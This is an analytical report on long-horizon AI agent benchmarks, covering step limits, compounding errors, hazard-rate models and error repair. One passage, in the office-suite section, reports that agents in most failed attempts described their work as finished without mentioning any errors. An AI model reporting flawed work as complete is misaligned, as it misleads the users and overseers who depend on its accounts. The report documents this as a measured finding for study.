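*CAP* gives no clear sign that scores fall as tasks involve more websites, as they should if crossing websites were the main difficulty. Tasks with more sites tend to be more complex, but agents did not score lower on more complex tasks. However, the data could easily hide a real effect. The evaluation set has 41 tasks with two sites, 80 with three, 22 with four, and 55 spread thinly over higher numbers. Even Manus, which had the highest success rate, completed only about 16 tasks in total. At that rate, it would complete about three of the two-site tasks and two of the four-site tasks, which is too few to show a trend.

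People completed only 10.0% of the tasks, barely more than Manus, although nothing in the tasks is beyond a graduate student with a browser. Xu and colleagues reviewed the failed human attempts and found that people typically left out one requirement in a long task. Some requirements are critical, and failing one reduces the score for that whole part of the task to zero. An agent or person can therefore do most of the work and still get a low partial completion score. *Odysseys* has no such rule, so its averaged scores are not comparable with partial completion in *CAP*.

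One missed requirement per task can't be the whole explanation, however, because people also passed only 35% of the individual checks on complex actions and 34% of those on visual items. This is probably because the judge receives only the final answer and the web pages it cites, so people get no credit for work they did but didn't write up. Comet and the human testers had the highest partial completion and the longest outputs, at about 104,000 and 71,000 tokens (word fragments). The other systems with a recorded length wrote fewer than 8,000. The judge seems reliable, since its verdicts matched human ones 96% of the time on a sample of 50 tasks.

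People scored 85% on *GTA*, where a task needs one short answer, and 10% on *CAP*, where every part of a long answer has to be right. Both sets include tasks that cross websites. An agent's 8% on *CAP* therefore reflects the kind of answer required as much as the number of sites.

### Computer tasks that take people hours

*OSWorld 2.0* tests longer tasks, using desktop programs and self-hosted copies of web services. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task on average, each a single action such as a click, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the reimbursement rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain.

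The researchers wanted tasks whose steps depend on one another, so they excluded tasks that are long only because they repeat the same work or combine unrelated errands. Fan-out should therefore matter less here than in the hard *Odysseys* tasks, although 43 of the 108 tasks still involve tracking many items.

The benchmark's binary and partial scores work like the perfect rate and the averaged rubric score in *Odysseys*, but the average task has about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the binary score, while Steel.dev's leaderboard ranks agents by partial score. The same run of Claude Opus 4.8 can therefore appear as 20.6% on Epoch AI's chart and 54.8% on Steel.dev's leaderboard.

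| Agent | Who ran the test | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At release, June 2026** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Benchmark authors | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark authors | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Benchmark authors | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | Benchmark authors | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | Benchmark authors | 4.6% | 22.1% |
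| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Benchmark authors | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| **Since release** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The first three agents could take several actions per step in these runs. The authors of *OSWorld 2.0* gave every model 500 steps.

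At the new benchmark's release, Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of its tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The same model scores 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Within the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models shown completed a longer one. GPT-5.5 completed only 14 tasks in total, so each of these rates depends on a handful of successes, but completion clearly falls as tasks get longer. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, but the agents missed at least one checkpoint every time.

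The drop in scores between the two versions of OSWorld has other causes besides task length. The new tasks involve an average of 2.4 applications or services, up from 1.35, and an agent must now pass all of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints to complete it.

Scores have risen quickly since June, but the newer results come from different setups. According to Steel.dev, the benchmark's August release changed both tasks and grading. Anthropic made further changes for its test of Fable 5.1, so that model's 41.7% is not comparable with the other scores. OpenAI and Google have published only partial scores for GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) and Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%), and both tested a subset of tasks that run offline. Snorkel AI's results are the easiest to compare with each other, because the company, which helped create the benchmark, tested both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself with a 500-step budget. Opus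 5's partial score seems fairly stable across setups, at 70.6% in Anthropic's test, 68.3% in Snorkel AI's and 70.2% in OpenAI's listing for the offline subset.

Partial scores are a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. Simular Sai's partial score is six points higher than Muse Spark 1.3's, but Sai completed a smaller share of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 at release but finished fewer tasks.

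The step budget can also change how agents rank. In the leaderboard results in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks with either 150 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7 completed only 4.6% with 150 steps, which makes GPT-5.5 look nearly three times as good at long tasks, but Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5 when both had 500 steps.

The same report shows that success on long web tasks does not always carry over to other long tasks. UI-Venus-2-27B's perfect rate on *Odysseys* was more than twice Sonnet 4.6's published rate. But on *OSWorld 2.0* with 150 steps, it completed 2.8% of tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 completed 4.6%.

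### Long work in one office suite

The latest agents do very well on fairly long browser tasks that stay within one set of applications. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent receives a short brief and one or more files, which it must edit using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 if the agent must deliver a second file. The agent can perform several actions per turn. A script checks the saved files item by item.

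GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% in December 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores are averages with partial credit, so they are best compared with the averaged rubric score on *Odysseys* rather than the perfect rate. The two measures differ little for Opus 5.5, which lost points on only two tasks, both of which involve following a drawn line, and got everything right on the other 50. It therefore completed at least 96% of the tasks in full.

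The 98% excludes another 25 banking tasks that Artificial Analysis built to be much longer. Each allows 350 to 900 turns, and the agent typically has to work through ten source files.

Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Five of the seven, including Opus 5.5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost nothing to errors in clicking, typing or saving. When the top models could open the files with code instead of looking at screenshots, their scores rose by two to three points. The length of the work therefore explains almost none of the remaining lost points.

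Repeating a task often produced the same mistake. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so these losses are not random and a second attempt would not fix them.

Agents also seldom noticed or admitted their errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. An agent that misreads a value in a spreadsheet task may lose one point, but in the Tesla lease task it would carry the error to the next website and have no reason to go back.

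### Factors that vary together

These 98% scores and Opus 4.6's 11.0% on hard *Odysseys* tasks come from different models, scoring methods and test conditions, so they don't show that agents can now handle length but not multiple websites. Opus 5.5 is several versions newer than Opus 4.6, and these two results don't show how it would do on *Odysseys*. The office score includes partial credit, and with partial credit Opus 4.6 scored 53.2% on the hard *Odysseys* tasks. The office agents also got the files they needed at the start, while the *Odysseys* agents had to find their information on live websites, some of which block automated visitors.

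Comparing tasks within one benchmark avoids some of these problems, because the model, the harness and the scoring stay the same, but the tasks still differ in several ways at once. In the baseball trip task, for example, the agent has to find a game at each of 30 stadiums on the league's official schedule, arrange travel between them, look for places to stay, find local food on Yelp and put everything into a shared document. The task has high fan-out, involves several websites and many actions, and its later stages depend on the earlier ones. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero on tasks of this kind, but too few steps, too many items to track, or trouble moving information between sites would explain those scores equally well.

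Hard *Odysseys* tasks combine many steps with many sites and mostly come from a separate pipeline, so statistical adjustment would do little to separate these causes. Separating them requires versions of the same task that differ in one respect. Cutting the trip to three stadiums would reduce the fan-out and the number of actions but keep the same websites and order of work. Putting all the information for 30 stadiums on one website would remove the moves between sites but leave the agent with just as many games to find. Doubling the agent's step budget would leave the task unchanged, so any improvement would have to come from the extra steps.

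## What probability predicts when small errors accumulate

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so success rates would fall with length even if every step were equally easy and moving between websites caused no trouble. Basic probability gives the expected rate of decline. Comparing this rate with real scores shows how much of the decline needs another explanation.

### The basic formula

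Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. When p is 99%, this chance is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
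| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The formula also implies that the success rate falls to a chosen value s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 99% reliability per step reaches a 50% success rate at 69 steps, and one with 99.5% reliability at 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that such a gain looks trivial on a short test but doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

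Tasks that repeat the same search for many items fail more often, just as longer tasks do. If an agent finds the right baseball game for 98% of stadiums, it gets all 30 right in only 55% of runs.

Multiplying by a factor q for each of the k sites accounts for trouble with individual websites, such as an unfamiliar layout, and gives a chance of success of pⁿ × qᵏ. For a task with 50 steps on four sites, where p is 0.99 and q is 0.95, that chance is 0.605 × 0.815, or 49%. The same 50 steps on one site would succeed 57% of the time, so the three extra sites lower the chance of success about as much as 15 extra steps would.

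Estimating q from benchmark scores is hard because tasks with more sites usually have more steps too. If every site adds ten steps, the values above give an 86% chance of getting through each site. But an agent with p = 0.985 and no extra risk of failure from the sites themselves would also have an 86% chance, so the two agents would get the same scores on every task.

### Testing the formula on Odysseys

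Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy *Odysseys* tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. If these tasks have 5, 7 and 10 planned steps (guesses that fit the definitions of the three levels), the formula gives a reliability per planned step of about 0.996 on easy tasks, 0.954 on medium tasks and 0.80 on hard tasks. If reliability had stayed at the easy level, the model would have completed about 96% of the hard tasks.

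Changing the assumed task lengths doesn't make the formula fit. With constant reliability, the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to task length, so hard tasks would have to be 99 times as long as easy ones, whether length is measured in planned steps, agent steps or clicks. That ratio depends heavily on the model's single failure on an easy task, but even if it had failed four easy tasks, hard tasks would have to be 24 times as long. Adding q doesn't fix this, because hard tasks don't involve 24 times as many websites.

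Either the steps in hard tasks are harder, or something other than errors ends the runs. With 200 steps instead of 100, Opus 4.6 had a perfect rate of 76.5% on the whole benchmark, or 153 tasks. At least 62 of those must have been hard, so its reliability per planned step on hard tasks was at least 0.945. Much of the apparent drop to 0.80 therefore came from the 100-step limit rather than from mistakes.

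### Why failures cluster

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which can be checked against the rubric scores. With 100 steps, Opus 4.6 satisfied 68.9% of rubric items on average, and tasks have about 6.1 items each. If each item independently had a 68.9% chance of being satisfied, the model would satisfy all of them in about 10% of tasks. It actually did so in 44.5% of tasks, so failures must cluster in some tasks.

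Errors cluster when some tasks are harder than others, even if errors within each task are independent. Suppose each task has six items, and an agent satisfies 95% of the items in half of its tasks and 43% in the other half. It satisfies 69% of items on average, close to the average for Opus 4.6, but it completes 37% of tasks perfectly, nearly all of them from the easier half.

Comparing tasks of similar difficulty removes some of this effect, but the clustering remains. On hard tasks, the average score of 53.2% predicts about two perfect runs out of 109, and Opus 4.6 had 12. On easy and medium tasks combined, the average of about 88% predicts a perfect rate of around 45%, and its actual rate was 85%. If these averages come from the same runs, the model got credit for only about 20% of the items in the 14 easy and medium tasks it failed, so when it failed one of these shorter tasks, it usually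 missed most of the task rather than one detail.

Some causes of failure affect many items at once. A run that reaches the step limit fails every item it hasn't completed, and Jang and colleagues report that Opus 4.6's runs with partial credit lasted 97.4 steps on average, close to the limit. A website that blocks the agent can also make many items fail. On tasks with 10 to 30 venues to visit, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often got stuck collecting schedules and never reached the flights, hotels or final document.

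Dependencies between sites also make failures cluster. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of doing its work correctly on each of four sites. If the four lookups are independent, it gets all four right 66% of the time, and its average score is 90%. If each lookup needs the previous answer, it still gets all four right 66% of the time, but its average score falls to 77% because an early error makes every later answer wrong. Someone who saw only the 77% average and assumed independence would predict that the agent gets all four right just 36% of the time.

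Successes and failures also cluster across repeated runs of the same task. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an estimate that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A 50% success rate therefore often means that a model can do half the tasks consistently, rather than that it has an even chance on each.

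### Half-lives and time horizons

METR's time-horizon data also allow a test of the formula over a much wider range of task lengths, though mainly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and a model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, in each minute a human would need for the task. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, as a radioactive isotope decays. If T is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is ½ raised to the power t/T. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would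 have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The model also predicts that an agent's 80% success horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

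People did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a parameter k, making the probability of success ½ raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a given 50% horizon.

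| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but more failures on short ones. It also makes high reliability harder to predict. According to Ord, this model's estimate of the horizon for 99% success is a twentieth of the estimate from the type of curve METR uses, and the data don't show which is right.

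A falling hazard could appear even if no agent became safer as it got further into a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that an agent gets through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks overall. On two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. A constant hazard across all tasks would give 25%, so the overall hazard appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.

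Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao has since proved the stronger result that a curve of the kind METR uses, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within every task. Zhao also found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the hazard falls within tasks. For some of the strongest models, the runs pointed to a rising hazard, but only if we assume that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same length.

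AI capabilities are still growing quickly but have become harder to measure, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that the time horizon doubles every four months, while METR's original 2025 paper put the doubling time at seven. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the older set of tasks.

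The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) doesn't dispute the exponential growth, but it found that task difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. This conflicts with the half-life model, which assumes that each additional minute of human time carries the same risk of failure.

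These horizons also leave out some of what makes web tasks long. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, verifying ten knee surgeons is largely a short task done ten times, even though an agent that works through them in a single run has ten chances to make a mistake.

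### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents can often undo a mistake by going back a page or correcting a form. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing the task becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

An agent that makes more errors can still complete more tasks if it repairs most of those errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none of its errors completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that errs on 5% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors completes 61%.

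Opus 4.6's results on easy tasks suggest that it corrects many of its own errors. One of its successful *Odysseys* runs took 50 agent steps. If that is typical of easy tasks, its 97.8% success rate on them means about one lasting error in every 2,200 steps. That estimate rests on a single failed task, but even four failures would mean only about one in 540. A model working from screenshots very likely misclicks or misreads more often than that, so most of its slips were probably harmless or soon corrected.

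An agent can repair only the errors it notices. A click that opens the wrong page is obvious from the next screenshot, but a misread price looks just like a correct one. Agents seldom reported errors of the second kind in Artificial Analysis' office tests, so r may be close to zero for these errors, even in an agent that recovers easily from a bad click.

Repairs also use up steps. If an agent makes five errors in a task that needs 100 steps, and each takes six steps to notice and undo, the run needs 130 steps. With a limit of 100, the agent fails even though it would have fixed every mistake given more steps. An error found late takes more steps to repair if later work depended on it. An agent that finds out at the end of the Tesla task that it misread the lease price has to repeat the rental search as well.

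### Reliability that falls during a run

So far we have assumed that p stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that almost every model they tried got the first step right nearly every time. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

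The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. At a constant 99% reliability per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline meant that the models were getting worse at individual steps as well as accumulating old mistakes.

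To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history given to the models so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. Using a larger model reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors.

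Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. That makes it a doubtful explanation for the *Odysseys* scores, since Jang and colleagues ran models at their highest reasoning effort where they could. Self-conditioning may matter more for agents that act without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also report it in agent benchmarks, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

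Self-conditioning, in which the record of an agent's past mistakes makes new ones more likely, can't lower the perfect rate if every error is final, because the first error has already made the task fail. It does harm when the agent repairs a mistake but the record of it stays in the history.

Zhao found that a model can become less reliable on the same steps simply because the task is longer. The task was a chain of small calculations, each starting from the previous result. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. In 800 runs of each version, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points.

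The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of the short task. A web task that involves finding 30 venues instead of three also starts with longer instructions and more to track. But a browser agent gets new information from the page at every step, so the effect may differ in size from the one in these arithmetic tasks.

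### Are long tasks doomed?

Some people conclude from pⁿ that language models can never be reliable on long tasks, because for any fixed p below 1 the chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues trace the assumptions behind this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who gave a talk in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

A given agent will do worse on longer tasks even if it can notice and repair some of its errors. If it repairs 90% of them, the remaining 10% still accumulate, and keeping the same success rate requires halving the rate of unrepaired errors each time the task length doubles. METR's trend suggests that newer models have repeatedly managed something like this, at least on software tasks. As p keeps improving, even small gains near 100% make much longer tasks possible, so it would be wrong to conclude that there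 is some length agents will never reach.

For browser agents, the open question is how many errors are final. Success rates alone can't answer it, because an agent that rarely errs and one that often errs but repairs its mistakes can have the same score. The two would differ in other ways:

| What researchers could observe | If most errors are final | If agents repair most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in successful runs | Very few | Many, each followed by a correction |
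| Effect of planting an error partway through | The run usually fails | The run usually succeeds but takes more steps |
| Effect of a larger step budget | Helps only runs that were still free of errors | Also helps runs that had gone wrong |

Researchers would need to choose planted errors carefully, because an obvious one, such as the wrong page, tests something different from a less obvious one, such as a wrong price in the agent's notes. A higher step limit also helps agents that were just slow, so researchers would have to check how the agent used the extra steps.

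To find out whether reliability falls in longer tasks, researchers could give an agent a short task and a longer one that begins with the same subtasks, then compare how often it completes those shared subtasks correctly. If p is constant, the success rate should be the same in both. If it is lower in the long task, accumulated errors can't explain the difference, because the agent has had the same number of chances to make them.

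## Experiments that vary task length and step budget

Researchers can test the effect of a step limit by giving the same agent more steps on the same tasks. They can test the effect of task length by lengthening the tasks while keeping the agent and the kind of work the same. Jang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 more steps on *Odysseys*, and the results suggest that the 100-step limit had caused more than half of the model's failures.

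### Doubling the limit on Odysseys

When Jang and colleagues doubled the limit to 200 steps, the model's perfect rate rose, as the table shows.

| Steps allowed | Perfect rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% | 89 |
| 120 | 50.5% | 101 |
| 150 | 59.5% | 119 |
| 180 | 67.0% | 134 |
| 200 | 76.5% | 153 |

The paper concludes that performance plateaus as the step budget grows, and in the original runs the curves flattened after about 80 steps. But in the longer runs, Opus 4.6 kept improving. The last 20 steps added 19 successful tasks, more than any earlier interval in the table.

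The starting count is slightly uncertain. Jang and colleagues give it as 86 of 200 tasks, or 43.0%, but their results by difficulty add up to 89, which matches the 44.5%. This three-task difference is small compared with the gain of more than 60 tasks.

The step limit explains much of the model's drop on hard tasks. With 100 steps, its perfect rate was 87 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. If it did no worse on easy and medium tasks with 200 steps than with 100, it must have completed between 62 and 76 of the 109 hard tasks, or 57% to 70%. Raising the limit would then have cut the gap to between 28 and 43 points, a reduction of half to two-thirds.

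Jang and colleagues also report results for 76 of the 80 generated hard tasks. Opus 4.6's success rate on these rose from about 10% to 64.5%, or from about 7 tasks to 49. The hard tasks account for roughly two-thirds of the additional successes.

Even with 200 steps, 29 runs reached the limit. Jang and colleagues estimate that unlimited steps could raise success to at most 86%, or 172 tasks, assuming that all 29 runs would eventually have succeeded. Adding 29 to the 153 successful tasks gives 182, or 91%, so their figure is right only if ten of the 29 runs had already satisfied every rubric item. That is possible because an item counts as soon as any step satisfies it, and the agent may keep working afterwards. In that case, the remaining 28 tasks failed in runs that ended before the limit, and more steps would not have helped. The 86% ceiling is optimistic because some of the 29 runs were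 probably stuck.

The two tests differed in more than the step limit. With 100 steps, at least 33 of the model's failures came from runs that ended before the limit, compared with 28 with 200 steps. Raising the limit can't change the outcome of a run that ends before reaching it, so at least five tasks must have turned out differently for another reason, such as chance or a change to a live website. This effect seems small compared with the gain of 64 tasks.

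### Why more steps did not help Qwen

On the same 76 hard tasks, Qwen3.5-9B completed one within 100 steps and no others by step 200. Only eight of its runs reached the limit. Even if all eight had eventually succeeded, it would have completed nine tasks, or 11.8%.

Jang and colleagues observed that Qwen often switched back and forth between tabs without covering what the task required. They had also prompted it for a final summary, which Qwen models often leave out, so a missing summary doesn't explain its failures. Its low score on these tasks reflects its ability, and the step limit barely affected it.

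Opus 4.6 and Qwen were only about eight points apart on these tasks with a limit of 100 steps, but 63 points apart with a limit of 200. A tight step limit can therefore make two very different agents look similar.

Extra steps also helped little in WebShop, the simulated online shop. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), doubling the limit from 15 to 30 steps on 1,502 tasks had little effect on the models' ranking. GPT-OSS-20B improved modestly but stayed well behind Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B barely changed.

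Outside the web, *Gym-Anything* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on long tasks in ordinary software. The model passed 2.0% of them with 50 steps, 2.5% with 100, 6.5% with 200, 7.5% with 500 and 11.5% with 2,000. Most of these tasks probably can't be done in 100 steps, so a test with that limit would be a poor measure of the model's ability. But even with 2,000 steps, the model failed nearly nine in ten tasks, so the limit explains only a small part of its failures.

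An agent that reaches its step limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more steps. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the limit from 50 to 300 steps on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the web. The median failed run used every step at each limit, while the median successful run stayed about the same length. The paper attributes many of the failures to the limit, and more runs succeeded as the limit rose. But an agent with no promising lead will also keep searching until it runs out of steps. The number of extra successes at a higher limit is therefore a better measure of how many failures the limit causes than the number of runs that reach it.

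### Equal limits and unequal work

The same step limit allows some models more actions than others. GPT-5.4 averages about two actions per model call and Opus 4.6 takes one, so if each step is one call, GPT-5.4 can take about as many actions in 100 steps as Opus 4.6 can in 200. In the original test, GPT-5.4 used fewer steps than Opus 4.6 but took more actions, averaging about 131 per run compared with 81.

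Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 44.5% to 33.5% when both have the same number of steps, and by 76.5% to 33.5% when both are allowed about the same number of actions. The second comparison is not entirely fair either, because Opus 4.6 sees the page after every action, while GPT-5.4 often takes several actions before seeing it again. Jang and colleagues report no 200-step result for GPT-5.4, but it would probably gain less from the extra steps, since it usually stopped well before the limit.

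What a step limit counts can also be unclear. Yuan and colleagues say that each *WebForge* task allows up to 50 browser actions, but Gemini 3 Flash averaged 65.5 actions on the hardest tasks when it had no screenshots. It averaged 41.4 turns, so the limit apparently applied to turns.

### Efficiency, time and cost

Jang and colleagues also measure how much an agent achieves per step. If an agent satisfies a share sᵢ of the rubric items on task i and takes nᵢ steps, its trajectory efficiency over N tasks is (s₁/n₁ + … + s_N/n_N)/N. An agent that satisfies every item of one task in 50 steps and half the items of another in 100 steps scores 2.0% on the first and 0.5% on the second, for a trajectory efficiency of 1.25%.

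GPT-5.4 has the highest efficiency at 1.15%, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini at 1.12% and Opus 4.6 at 1.06%. GPT-5.4 Mini's efficiency is high even though it fully completed only 10.5% of the tasks, because it stopped after 42 steps on average. Taking several actions per step also raises a model's efficiency on this measure. If efficiency were calculated per action, GPT-5.4's would be only about half as high.

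With 200 steps, Opus 4.6 had an efficiency of 1.08%, almost the same as before. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that it was still doing useful work after step 100. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the efficiency of a run that satisfies 60% of the items in 100 steps and the rest by step 160 goes from 0.60% to 0.63%. But short runs influence this average the most, so the 64 additional completed tasks are stronger evidence.

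These extra steps are slow and expensive. At the rate of the 100-step runs, a 200-step run with Opus 4.6 would take about an hour and cost $5. The cost may be higher, because the harness sends the model a longer history at each step unless it trims or caches that history. Jang and colleagues point out that even a 100-step run, at half an hour, takes far longer than people would want to wait for any of these tasks.

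### Making the tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, varied the tasks instead of the step limit. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon H*, the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8. A short task still counts as short if an agent takes 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one of them.

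They lengthened tasks in two ways. The first was to combine several short tasks into one request. If s tasks have intrinsic horizons H₁* to Hₛ*, the combined horizon is H₁* + … + Hₛ* + ε, where ε is the extra work of switching between tasks and checking results. For example, combining tasks of 8, 5 and 6 actions with two extra actions would give a horizon of 21. The second was to insert steps that even a perfect agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it.

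| Domain | Basis for the tasks | How the tasks grew | Levels | Where success fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | WebArena | Combining tasks | 1–4 | Collapsed after very few additions |
| Operating system commands | AgentBench | Inserting steps | 1–8 | Moderate until later levels |
| Databases | MAC-SQL | Inserting steps | 1–8 | Moderate until later levels |
| Simulated robot arms | Isaac Sim | Combining tasks | 1–5 | Fell steeply from the start |

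Only the first row concerns browser agents. The models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 (both from 2025), completed 185 of 767 web runs (24.1%) across all task lengths.

Wang and colleagues found that in each domain, success dropped sharply beyond some task length rather than declining steadily. For the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If these four settings combine one, two, three and four tasks, constant reliability (the pⁿ model) would predict 93%, 86%, 79% and 74%. Accumulated risk therefore explains only a small part of the fall. However, these agents wrote a complete plan before the robot moved, so they could not see and fix mistakes as a browser agent can.

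The web result also seems worse than we would expect if the agent's reliability on each part stayed constant. Wang and colleagues started only from WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, so combinations of a few should have remained fairly easy. But some of those baseline successes may have been lucky. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each part would complete only 51% of three-part tasks, even if its reliability stayed constant.

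Grading and step limits may have contributed too. In one of the paper's web examples, the agent cancels an order but fails because it replies with a sentence instead of the single word "Canceled". A request with three parts has three such chances to fail. Another example ends at the harness's 60-step limit, although the agent wasted many of those steps on a shop's video game category after finding the answer. If the limit stayed the same as the tasks grew, HORIZON has the same problem as the 100-step *Odysseys* test.

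The published examples of combined web tasks mostly use a single site. One asks for customers' opinions of a brush and the totals of two orders, all from the same shop. This suggests that agents can struggle with longer tasks even when no websites are added. However, the longer requests also contain more goals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of taking more actions.

Each new level on the web adds an entire task, while a level in the operating system tests typically adds one or two permission checks. The table therefore doesn't show that web agents are more fragile than database agents. Comparing domains fairly would require plotting success against H* instead of the level.

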